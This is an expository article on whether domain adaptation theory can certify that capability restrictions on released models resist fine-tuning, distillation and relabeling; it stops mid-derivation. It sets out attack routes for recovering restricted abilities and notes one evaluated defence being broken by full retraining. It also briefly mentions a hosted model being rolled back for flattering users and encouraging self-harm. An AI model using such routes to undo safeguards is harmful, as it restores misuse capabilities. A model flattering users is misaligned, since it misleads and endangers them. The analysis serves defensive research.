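# Can domain adaptation theory bound how well capability restrictions resist transfer?

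## What is a capability restriction, and what would count as a bound on its resistance?

A capability restriction is a training step, or a choice of training data, meant to leave a machine-learning model poor at one kind of input but good at the rest. Some restrictions have a commercial motive. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted owners to be able to license a classifier for one sort of data without the buyer using it on another. Other restrictions are meant to prevent misuse. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) aimed to stop people from adapting public image models to guess private traits from photographs or to generate unsafe pictures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two counterparts for language models: filtering hazardous text out of the training data, and "unlearning"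 it afterwards.

Someone may later try to restore the restricted ability. Whether mathematics can set a lower bound on how hard that is depends first on what "hard" means, since the word is used for at least three different quantities.

### A running example

MNIST is a collection of plain greyscale images of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M lays MNIST digits over varied backgrounds. Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST-M in the ordinary way to label each image with a digit from 0 to 9. It labelled 91.3% of MNIST-M images correctly and 97.0% of MNIST images, though it had never trained on MNIST. They then trained a second network by non-transferable learning, a method that rewards accuracy on one collection and errors on the other. This network scored 89.2% on MNIST-M and 11.7% on MNIST, about what random guessing would give.

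The standard vocabulary for this situation comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). A *domain* is a distribution $D$ over inputs together with a *labelling function* $f$ that gives the right answer for each input. The allowed domain, A, is MNIST-M with its correct digits, and the restricted domain, R, is MNIST with its correct digits. Their input distributions differ because MNIST-M images have busy backgrounds and MNIST images have plain ones, but in both domains the right answer is the digit shown.

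A *hypothesis* $h$ is any rule that takes inputs to labels, so a trained network is a hypothesis. Its *error* on R is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn R image wrong:

$$\varepsilon_R(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D_R}[h(x) \neq f_R(x)]$$

and likewise for A. (Ben-David and colleagues work with two labels, 0 and 1, and let $f$ take values in between where the labelling is uncertain; with ten definite labels, error is simply the rate of wrong answers.) The restricted digit reader has an error of 10.8% on A and 88.3% on R.

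The last term is the *hypothesis class*, $H$, the set of all predictors that a given architecture or learning method can produce. For the digit reader, $H$ is the set of functions the network can compute as its weights vary. It includes both the ordinary network and the restricted one, so the architecture can read both collections, but the developer has picked a member of $H$ that does not. An attacker wants to get from that member to a better one.

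### Routes to recovery

Recovery is the return of good performance on R after someone modifies, copies or reinterprets the released model. The main routes make different demands.

| Route | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on R | Weights | Labelled examples from R |
| Fine-tuning on A | Weights | Some examples from A, none from R |
| Adaptation with unlabelled R data | Weights | Inputs from R, no labels |
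| Distillation | Answers to queries | A set of inputs, Q |
| Relabeling | Answers to queries, or weights if the attacker refits the last layer | Some labelled examples from R, unless the attacker already knows the rule |

Fine-tuning, which means further training of the released weights, is the obvious attack for someone with labelled R images, but such labels may be hard to get. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) calls their availability a strong assumption and also tests attackers who have less. Although the model already performs well on A, fine-tuning that repairs its behaviour on slightly distorted A images can also undo the suppression of R. An attacker with unlabelled R images can use the model's own outputs, and the way the images cluster, in place of the missing labels.

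In distillation, the attacker trains a second model, the student, to imitate the degraded model's answers on the inputs Q, without changing the degraded model's weights. This is possible even when the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to the outputs. What the student learns about R depends on what Q contains and how the degraded model answers those inputs.

Relabeling works because a wrong answer can still be informative. One method in Hong and colleagues' survey trains the network to output, on R, the correct label plus one. A digit classifier trained this way outputs 4 when shown a 3, and anyone who knows the rule can subtract one to get a working classifier. A more general version of relabeling keeps the network's internal features, the numbers its last layer takes as input, and fits a new last layer to them.

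### Error at release, error after attack, recovery cost

An experiment by Deng and colleagues shows how much the three quantities can differ. They started from a network trained on ImageNette, an easy ten-class set of photographs, and made CIFAR-10, a different ten-class set, the restricted domain. They then fine-tuned all the weights on labelled CIFAR-10 images, with 250 updates per epoch, and recorded accuracy on R throughout. Their method, SOPHON, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and pushes the model towards weights from which those attacks fail.

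| Accuracy on R (%) | At release | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network, no pretraining | – | 49.1 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary pretrained network | 9.3 | 42.8 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
| Restricted by non-transferable learning | 10.3 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| Restricted by SOPHON | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

*Error on R at release* is the easiest quantity to measure and the least useful, because an unrestricted model can also have a high error. The network restricted by non-transferable learning has an error of 89.7%. The ordinary network, which has no restriction, has an error of 90.7% because it was trained on a different set of classes and has not yet learned the new ones.

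*Error on R after an attack* is meaningful only when the attack and its budget are specified. For the same restricted network, the error is 88.3% after one epoch, 27.5% after five and 15.6% after twenty.

*Recovery cost* instead fixes the error that the attacker would accept and measures how many labelled examples, training steps or units of compute it takes to reach it. If the attacker wants 60% accuracy, the network restricted by non-transferable learning reaches it within five epochs, and a fresh network takes about ten. If the attacker wants 80%, the restricted network takes between five and ten epochs, and the fresh one has not reached it after twenty. Recovery cost is therefore a curve, with one value for each threshold.

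Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this precise as a hitting time. For a fixed attack protocol, which specifies the weights to update, the optimizer and the step sizes, the hitting time is the smallest number of updates $t$ after which the expected loss on the attacker's dataset is at or below a chosen threshold. It is infinite if that never happens. The loss is measured on the attacker's own training examples, and a model can fit those without doing equally well on fresh inputs from R. A large hitting time also doesn't imply an expensive attack. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

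### What a certificate is

A certificate is a proved lower bound on error after an attack, or on recovery cost, for a stated class of attacks. Call the class $K$, and write $a(h)$ for the model that attack $a$ makes out of the release $h$. A certificate on error has the form

$$\varepsilon_R(a(h)) \geq e \quad \text{for every } a \in K.$$

Under a certificate on cost, every attack in $K$ must incur a cost of at least $c$ to reduce error on R to $e$ or below. This also gives a bound on error, because any attack in $K$ with a cost below $c$ leaves error on R above $e$.

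In Rosati and colleagues' version, the developer computes a statistic from the release. The certificate is a function of that statistic and never exceeds the hitting time of the fastest attack in the class. A bound of one update would be uninformative, because any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one.

A certificate differs from a good experimental result because it covers every attack in $K$. SOPHON held accuracy on R to 15.2% in the table above, and Deng and colleagues varied the optimizer, learning rate and batch size without breaking it. Hong and colleagues later attacked the same method with a different network, on the image sets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using a tenth of the training data. Accuracy on R began at 24.8%. Retraining only the last layer left it at 24.5% or lower, while retraining all the weights raised it to 72.9%. A certificate whose $K$ contained only last-layer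 attacks might well have been true of those models, but it would not have protected them against retraining all the weights.

### The from-scratch ceiling

There is a level above which no restriction can push recovery cost. An attacker with enough labelled R data and computing power can throw the released weights away and train something else, and the price of doing so is the same whatever the developer did to the release. Write $C(h, e)$ for the cheapest way of reaching error $e$ on R with the release $h$ in hand, and $C_0(e)$ for the cheapest way without it. Ignoring $h$ is always an option, so

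$$C(h, e) \leq C_0(e).$$

The SOPHON row illustrates the ceiling: twenty epochs of fine-tuning on that network yield 15.2%, while the same effort on a fresh network yields 62.7%. As Deng and colleagues say, an attacker in that position starts afresh. The 47 points of apparent resistance therefore give the developer no added protection.

The room below the ceiling depends on the task. Training a new digit reader takes so little compute that even a perfect certificate for the restricted one would have little practical value. For a large language model, learning R from scratch can require pretraining, which takes far more compute than an afternoon of fine-tuning, so a restriction could in principle make the attacker do much more work. The ceiling can also fall after release, because "without the released model" includes starting from any other model, including one published later. In the table,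 an ordinary pretrained network passes the fresh network's final score within five epochs.

Researchers often deal with the ceiling by defining the threat model to exclude attackers who could reach it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes anyone with the budget to train from scratch or to distil. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which protects a small safety-critical part of the weights and leaves the rest open, grants that a much richer attacker could train or repurpose a separate model. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on image protection in diffusion models, excludes replacements trained on the released model's outputs, on the ground that no defence in the weights can in principle withstand them. These exclusions are sensible, but they shrink $K$, so the resulting guarantee doesn't cover the excluded attackers.

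### Open weights, and the appeal of domain adaptation theory

The question is most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, in the same way, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the premise that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

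Users who download a model can also switch off the input and output filters that would protect a hosted version, leaving only the safeguards the developer built into the weights. Those safeguards have to hold against attacks that people invent after the release. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only aim to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Before an irreversible release, a developer who wants to rely on that burden needs a lower bound on the fine-tuning and data required to recover the restricted capability.

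Domain adaptation theory bounds a model's error on one domain by its error on another plus a measure of how far apart the two domains are. It seems suited to studying restrictions, since a restriction is an attempt to widen the gap between a model's errors on two domains. But the theory is usually used to guarantee low error on a new domain, as when someone adapts a spam filter to another user's mail, and the developer of a restricted model needs a guarantee that error will stay high.

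## What does the domain adaptation bound say?

The central theorem of Ben-David and colleagues puts an upper limit on a classifier's error in a domain for which nobody has labels. Every hypothesis $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_R(h) \leq \varepsilon_A(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_A, D_R) + \lambda.$$

Their proof is for two labels, but it also works for the ten digits of the running example.

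### The terms and the proof

The proof compares predictors with each other as well as with the correct answers. The disagreement $\varepsilon_D(h, h')$ is the probability that predictors $h$ and $h'$ give different answers on an input drawn from $D$. Anyone with unlabelled inputs from $D$ can estimate it.

The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference, over all pairs in $H$, between how often the pair disagree on one domain and on the other:

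$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_A, D_R) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in H} |\varepsilon_A(h, h') - \varepsilon_R(h, h')|.$$

The divergence ranges from 0 to 2, so half of it ranges from 0 to 1. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_A(h) + \varepsilon_R(h)$ that any single member of $H$ achieves, and $h^*$ is the member that achieves it.

The proof takes three steps.

1. If $h$ gets an R input wrong, then either $h^*$ also gets it wrong or the two disagree. Hence $\varepsilon_R(h) \leq \varepsilon_R(h^*) + \varepsilon_R(h, h^*)$. This is the triangle inequality for disagreement, and it brings in half of $\lambda$'s sum.
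2. Both $h$ and $h^*$ belong to $H$, so their disagreement on R exceeds their disagreement on A by at most half the divergence: $\varepsilon_R(h, h^*) \leq \varepsilon_A(h, h^*) + \frac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}$.
3. Wherever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on A, at least one of them is wrong, so $\varepsilon_A(h, h^*) \leq \varepsilon_A(h) + \varepsilon_A(h^*)$. This brings in the error on A and the rest of $\lambda$.

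Substituting each line into the one before gives the theorem.

Suppose a model's error on A is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10, and $\lambda$ is 0.03, the sum of $h^*$'s errors of 0.01 on A and 0.02 on R. The model and $h^*$ then disagree on at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 of A inputs, and so on at most 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 of R inputs. Since $h^*$ is wrong on 0.02 of R inputs, the model's error on R could be anywhere from 0 to 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18.

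Most of the slack comes from step 2, which bounds the change in disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ by the largest such change for any pair in $H$.

### When the sum is too large to help

If half the divergence is 0.60 instead of 0.10, the limit on the same model's error is 0.68. Guessing at random between two labels has an expected error of 0.5, so a limit of 0.68 doesn't guarantee that the model does better than chance. A limit above 1 holds for every predictor, and learning theorists call such a bound vacuous.

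The sum can reach that level even when the model is perfect. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One domain puts half its inputs at −1 and half at +1, while the other puts them at −2 and +2. $H$ contains every rule of the form "answer 1 if the input is above $c$". The rules with $c = -1.5$ and $c = 1.5$ disagree on every input in the first domain and on none in the second, so half the divergence is 1, its maximum. Suppose the right answer is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The rule with $c = 0$ then makes no mistakes on either domain and $\lambda$ is 0, yet the theorem limits that rule's error only to 1. The bound is this loose because the theorem uses the same divergence for every rule in $H$, and the two bad thresholds raise it to its maximum.

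### Estimating the divergence without labels

Ben-David and colleagues initially proved a cruder bound, which used the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any event. Nobody can estimate that quantity reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that no predictor in $H$ could exploit. Considering only sets on which members of $H$ disagree deals with both problems, at least in principle.

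The estimate comes from a classification task. Label every input from A with 0 and every input from R with 1, discard the original labels, and train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. With samples of equal size, if the best available classifier gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong, the divergence between the samples is

$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2e).$$

The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess ($e = 0.5$) and 2 when it is perfect. The 0.10 in the example above corresponds to a best classifier that is wrong 45% of the time, so the theorem gives a useful limit only when the domains are very hard to tell apart.

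"Best available" means best among the classifiers that mark where two members of $H$ disagree, a set at least as rich in practice as $H$ itself. The divergence therefore depends on the choice of $H$. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intermingled clouds of points, which a linear classifier cannot separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well. The divergence between the same two clouds is larger for the richer, nonlinear class, and deep networks are a very rich class.

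A trained classifier also tends to underestimate the divergence. Training rarely finds the best separator, and for linear classifiers finding it is computationally intractable in general. An imperfect separator has a larger $e$ and so gives a smaller divergence. The theorem requires a value at least as large as the true divergence, so using this estimate may not give a valid bound. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this and used their estimate as a guide to which domains were closer.

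Finite samples add a further term. With $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the theorem holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if one uses the sample divergence and adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that $H$ can label in every possible way. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the term comes to about 9.7. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. They left the term out of their plots, which they offered as a guide to the shape of the error curve. Even without it, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half.

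### Why λ needs labels from both domains

The divergence depends only on the inputs, so the theorem needs another term, $\lambda$, to account for the labels. If two domains have identical inputs and opposite labels, the divergence is 0, but a perfect classifier for one is wrong about everything in the other. Here $\lambda$ is 1, because any predictor's error rates on the two domains add up to 1.

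$\lambda$ depends on how well the best joint predictor does on R, so it cannot be estimated from unlabelled R inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate $\lambda$ would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain. They judged $\lambda$ negligible for product reviews because words of praise and complaint mean much the same across products. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), a method for predicting accuracy on new domains, sets $\lambda$ to zero by assuming that both domains share one labelling rule and that $H$ contains it.

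A developer who restricts a model is better placed, because they usually had labelled R data to degrade the model's performance on R. With those labels, the sum of any trained network's errors on the two domains gives an upper limit on $\lambda$. The ordinary digit reader of Wang and colleagues had an error of 0.087 on MNIST-M and 0.030 on MNIST, so $\lambda$ for that architecture is at most 0.117, ignoring sampling error. The same reasoning applies to most capability restrictions, since the developer typically starts from a model, or at least an architecture, that can do both tasks. A small $\lambda$ helps someone adapting a classifier, which is a problem for a developer who wants a restriction to resist transfer.

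### Divergence between inputs and divergence between features

As defined so far, the divergence depends on the two collections of inputs and on $H$, but not on the released weights. If a developer trains a network normally and then restricts it without changing the architecture, $H$ stays the same, and so do the divergence and $\lambda$.

On MNIST-M, the ordinary digit reader has an error of 0.087 and the restricted one 0.108, so they disagree on at most 0.195 of the images. On MNIST, their errors are 0.030 and 0.883, so they disagree on at least 0.853. This pair alone therefore makes half the divergence at least $0.853 - 0.195 = 0.658$. The theorem's bound on the ordinary network's MNIST error is then at least $0.087 + 0.658 = 0.745$, while its actual error is 0.030. If $H$ contains a restricted network, the bound is loose for all the others, including unmodified ones.

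Another version of the theorem does depend on the released model. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) fixes a map $\varphi$ from inputs to features and lets the hypothesis class act on the features. For a neural network, $\varphi$ is everything up to the last layer, and the class is the set $G$ of possible last layers. The divergence measures how well pairs of last layers can distinguish the A features from the R features. The joint error, $\lambda_\varphi$, is the lowest combined error that any last layer can achieve on the two domains with those features. Fixing $\varphi$ leaves fewer predictors, so the divergence cannot rise and the joint error cannot fall.

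Their experiment adapted a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from financial news to biomedical abstracts. They estimated a version of the divergence that also ranges from 0 to 2.

| Features | Training loss on news | Estimated distance | Tagging error on abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 3 million | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| 200 random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
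| 200 learned from words common to both | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

Changing the features while keeping the same texts reduced the distance from near its maximum to about a tenth of that maximum. The random combinations show that a small distance is not enough, because they made the two kinds of text harder to tell apart but also made nouns harder to tell from verbs.

Non-transferable learning often works in the opposite direction, by pushing the features of A and R apart. For the restricted digit reader, the feature version of the theorem requires

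$$\tfrac{1}{2} d_\varphi + \lambda_\varphi \geq 0.883 - 0.108 = 0.775,$$

where $d_\varphi$ is the divergence between the features. The inequality leaves open how the 0.775 divides between the two terms, and the division matters a great deal to an attacker. If $\lambda_\varphi$ is small, some last layer reads both collections well from the existing features, and the attacker only has to find it. If $\lambda_\varphi$ is large, no last layer will do, and the attacker has to change the features. An attacker who fine-tunes all the weights replaces $\varphi$ itself, and a divergence measured on the released features doesn't describe the new ones.

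### Variants

Later work has mostly kept the shape of the theorem and changed how it measures distance, or which predictors it covers.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation* (2009), replaced the count of disagreements with a general loss $\ell$, so that the theory could cover numerical predictions. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_\ell(D_A, D_R) = \sup_{h, h' \in H} \left| \mathbb{E}_{A}\,\ell(h(x), h'(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\ell(h(x), h'(x)) \right|.$$

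When $\ell$ counts disagreements, this is half the HΔH-divergence. They also replaced $\lambda$ with a term built from the best predictor for each domain separately, which makes the bound tighter when the same predictor is best in both. The theorem, as Redko and colleagues state it, requires a loss that is symmetric and bounded and obeys the triangle inequality. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, meets none of these conditions, so the result does not apply directly to the loss that a fine-tuning attacker would watch.

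PAC-Bayes versions bound the average error of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$ over $H$, for instance a cloud of weights around a trained network. Draw two predictors from $\rho$ and classify an input with two possible labels. If exactly one of the pair is wrong, they disagree. Average error is therefore half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both are wrong. The gap in average error between R and A follows at once:

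$$\varepsilon_R(\rho) - \varepsilon_A(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_R(\rho) - d_A(\rho)\right] + \left[e_R(\rho) - e_A(\rho)\right],$$

with $d$ for disagreement and $e$ for shared mistakes. The worst pair in $H$ has gone, and the trained weights matter even when one measures distance on raw inputs. Unlabelled data suffice for the first bracket. The second needs labels from R, so the difficulty with $\lambda$ returns in another form.

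Optimal-transport versions of the bound use the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of inputs or features into the other. This distance is easier to compute than a supremum over networks, but these versions require the loss to change smoothly as inputs move, and most keep a term that depends on unknown labels.

### How tight are the bounds for deep networks?

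*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 published bounds. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the second domain.

Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two tasks chosen to be easy for the theory. One task was to classify whether a digit was below 5, using mixtures of MNIST and MNIST-M with more MNIST-M images among the high digits in one domain and among the low digits in the other. The other task used chest X-rays. In their basic form, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. The main cause was the term for learning from a finite sample, which some of the bounds multiply by a measure of domain shift. They got some of the bounds below 1 by training briefly on part of the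 data, centring a reference distribution on the resulting weights, and penalizing only how far further training moved the network from those weights.

The tightest bound that needed no labels from the second domain reweights examples from the first to resemble the second. It requires every kind of input in the second domain to occur in the first as well. Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the weights were known exactly, and the mixtures met the overlap condition by design, with no input more than about 11 times as common in one domain as in the other. In a capability restriction, the two domains usually lack this overlap. Plain MNIST digits are practically absent from MNIST-M, for example, so reweighting MNIST-M images cannot make that dataset resemble MNIST.

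Distance may also be a poor predictor of error after transfer. Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, compared three standard distances with this error on six pairs of language tasks and concluded that none of them tracked it. The figures support this for two of the three. For example, the pair with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence had the second-highest error. Wasserstein distance, however, tracked error closely, though six pairs are too few to settle whether distance predicts error.

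The tightest recent results bound the error of one trained model instead of covering all of $H$. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use the fact that a model's error on the new domain equals its error on the old one plus the change in its disagreement with the true labels. Because the true labels on the new domain are unknown, they train a "critic" to agree with the model on the old domain and disagree with it as much as possible on the new one. If the critic's change in disagreement is at least as large as that of the true labels, substituting it gives a valid bound on the new-domain error. They could not prove that this condition holds in general.

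They tested the method on 11 sets of images, using linear critics. The bound held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 0.15 on average when the critics used the models' output scores. It always held when the critics used the richer internal features, but was off by 0.28. The score-based bound held in only 75% of cases for models trained to make the two domains' features indistinguishable, because such training hides the differences that a critic needs.

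Tightening the bound further has made it somewhat less reliable. Mishra and Liu trained the critic not to seek disagreement where the domains overlap, which reduced the average gap from 0.153 to 0.119 in their tests and coverage from 99% to 93%. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses used to train both kinds of critic can miss the largest disagreement when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. A critic that misses it makes the bound look tighter than it should be. The paper's corrected loss found the largest value in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and domain shift, but its bounds still failed more often than the stated rate when that rate was very low.

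Rosenfeld and Garg justify their condition by pointing out that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model look bad, but in a capability restriction the developer chooses the model to do badly on the true labels. The restricted digit reader's disagreement with those labels rises by 0.775 between MNIST-M and MNIST. A valid critic's disagreement with the network must therefore rise by at least as much, which makes the limit on error at least 0.883. That limit would be a correct warning to a buyer who hoped to use the network on MNIST. It would not reassure the developer, because an upper limit of 0.883 also holds for the ordinary network, which gets 3% of MNIST wrong.

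## Can the bound be turned round to guarantee that error stays high?

The bound can be turned round, but the guarantee holds only for a fixed model, not one that an attacker has retrained. Swapping the domains in the theorem gives a lower limit on the model's error, so a developer who has measured high error on R can infer that error is also high on similar inputs. Researchers have proved other lower bounds on error, but these assume attackers much weaker than one who fine-tunes on labelled R data.

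### A large divergence does not imply a high error

Pushing the domains apart raises the theorem's upper limit on the error on R, but the error itself need not rise. It can be 0 even when the limit is 1, as the threshold rules of Amoukou and colleagues showed.

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes two more domains for which this is true. Inputs from A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −0.5 and 0 below it. Inputs from R are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1.5 and 0 above it. Let $H$ contain every rule that answers 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. The interval from −0.5 to 1.5 gets every input in both domains right, so $\lambda$ is 0.

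The divergence is nevertheless at its maximum. The intervals from −1 to 0 and from 3 to 4 disagree on every A input and on no R input, so half the divergence is 1. The theorem therefore allows any error on R.

The developer's choice of rule determines the error on R. Suppose the interval always starts at −0.5, so that the error on A stays at 0. If it ends at 0.5, the rule outputs 0 throughout R and is wrong on half the inputs. If it ends at 1.25, the error on R is 0.25, and if it ends at 1.5, the error is 0. The divergence is the same in each case. The rule that ends at 0.5 is a simple example of a capability restriction, and an attacker can remove the restriction by moving one endpoint.

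### Swapping the domains

Let N be a domain near R, such as the same kind of handwritten digits from a different scanner. A developer who has measured a high error on R may want to know that the error is also high on N, where they have no labels. The theorem holds for any two domains, so N can take the place of A:

$$\varepsilon_R(h) \leq \varepsilon_N(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_R, D_N) + \lambda_{RN}.$$

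Here $\lambda_{RN}$ is the joint error on R and N. Moving terms across gives a lower limit on the error on N:

$$\varepsilon_N(h) \geq \varepsilon_R(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_R, D_N) - \lambda_{RN}.$$

Suppose a model gets half of R wrong, half the divergence between R and N is 0.10, and $\lambda_{RN}$ is 0.05. The model's error on N is then at least 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.35. The degradation extends to nearby domains, though it may be weaker there. In this example, the model could still be right up to 65% of the time on N. With two labels, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so part of the ability may survive.

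The inequality has to include the joint error because N could have the same inputs as R but opposite correct answers. A model that is wrong on 90% of R would then be right on 90% of N.

For deep networks, half the divergence will seldom be as small as 0.10, because a rich class is likely to contain two networks that agree on images from one scanner and disagree on images from the other. A developer who has kept the unrestricted model, $u$, can avoid this problem. Wherever $h$ and $u$ disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so

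$$\varepsilon_N(h) \geq \varepsilon_N(h, u) - \varepsilon_N(u).$$

The developer can measure the disagreement $\varepsilon_N(h, u)$ using only unlabelled inputs from N. If the restricted and unrestricted models disagree on 40% of these inputs and the unrestricted model is wrong on at most 4%, the restricted model is wrong on at least 36%. The developer still has to measure or assume the unrestricted model's error on N, but that is often easier to defend than an assumption about every pair of networks in $H$.

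### How far apart A and R must be

The original theorem also gives a condition that every restriction has to meet. Subtracting the error on A from both sides leaves

$$\varepsilon_R(h) - \varepsilon_A(h) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_A, D_R) + \lambda.$$

A restricted model with errors of 0.05 on A and 0.50 on R can exist only if the right-hand side is at least 0.45. The developer usually starts from a model that does both tasks well, so $\lambda$ is small and the divergence has to make up nearly all of that 0.45.

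If the members of $H$ can barely separate the two domains, a developer cannot degrade a model's accuracy on one and preserve it on the other. With half the divergence at 0.15 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, the two errors can differ by at most 0.20, so a model that gets half of R wrong must get at least 30% of A wrong. This constrains simple classifiers, but deep networks can usually separate A from R.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a related inequality that involves neither $H$ nor $\lambda$. Suppose the two domains share one labelling rule and every input is at least $C$ times as likely in A as in R, with $C$ above 0. Any mistake that is common in R must then be fairly common in A too, and

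$$\varepsilon_R(h) \leq \varepsilon_A(h) / C.$$

For errors of 0.05 and 0.50, $C$ can be at most 0.1, so some inputs must be at least ten times as common in R as in A. The restricted digit reader's errors of 0.108 and 0.883 require a factor of about eight. MNIST easily meets this requirement because its plain backgrounds hardly occur in MNIST-M.

Together, the theorem and its reversal bound a restricted model's error on inputs that lie between A and R. For example, suppose the model with errors of 0.05 on A and 0.50 on R is applied to a domain N, and half the divergence plus the joint error comes to 0.15 between N and R and 0.40 between N and A. Its error on N must be at least 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 and at most 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. A developer could use this calculation to check whether a restriction is likely to impair legitimate uses that resemble the restricted ones.

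Meeting these conditions is no evidence that a restriction will last. In the interval example, A and R are as far apart as two domains can be, whether the developer releases the rule that fails on half of R or the rule that makes no mistakes.

### Why neither result survives retraining

The reversed inequality holds for every member of $H$, including any network an attacker produces by fine-tuning within the same architecture. But the lower limit it gives depends on that network's own error on R, which the attacker has reduced. If fine-tuning brings the error on R down from 0.50 to 0.04, the lower limit on N in the earlier example becomes 0.04 − 0.15, which is below zero. The gap condition doesn't help either, because it only limits the difference between the errors from above, and the attacker is making that difference smaller.

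The definition of $\lambda$ rules out any useful lower limit on error on R that holds for every predictor in $H$. The errors of the best joint predictor $h^*$ on A and R add up to $\lambda$, and neither can be negative, so its error on R is at most $\lambda$. A lower limit that holds for all of $H$ also holds for $h^*$, so it cannot exceed $\lambda$.

For the digit readers, $H$ also contains the ordinary network, which has an error of 3.0% on MNIST. A lower bound on MNIST error that holds for every member of $H$ therefore can't be above 3.0%, however badly the restricted network does.

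Requiring the attacker's model to stay accurate on A does not raise the cap much, because the error of $h^*$ on A is also at most $\lambda$. An attacker who recovers R need not lose accuracy on A. For example, the ordinary digit reader is more accurate than the restricted one on both collections.

The developer could try to raise $\lambda$ by releasing a less capable architecture. In the interval example, suppose $H$ contains only rules of the form "answer 1 above $c$". No choice of $c$ gets more than half of R right, so an error of at least 0.5 on R is guaranteed for every rule in $H$. But an attacker can add a second threshold, which turns the rule into an interval and allows a perfect score. Someone who has downloaded a network's weights can likewise add layers to it. A guarantee over a small $H$ therefore covers only attackers who keep the architecture they were given. Making $H$ large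 enough to cover the others brings the cap on the guaranteed error close to zero.

A useful certificate therefore has to cover fewer predictors than $H$ contains. It could, for instance, cover only those that an attacker can reach from the released weights with a given number of examples or training steps. Neither $\lambda$ nor the divergence between the inputs depends on the released weights, the number of examples or the number of training steps, so both are the same for an attacker with ten labelled images as for one with ten million.

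### A lower bound for a shared last layer

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sum of the errors on the two domains for a smaller set of predictors, those that use a fixed feature map $\varphi$ and the same last layer on both domains.

The bound uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions an item is drawn from, the divergence is the amount of information the item gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap. The maximum of 1 shows that the logarithms have base 2, since natural logarithms would give 0.693. The square root of the divergence, $d_{JS}$, is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

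Let $Y_A$ and $Y_R$ be the distributions of right answers in the two domains, and $Z_A$ and $Z_R$ the distributions of features. Suppose there are two labels and the right answers are at least as far apart as the features:
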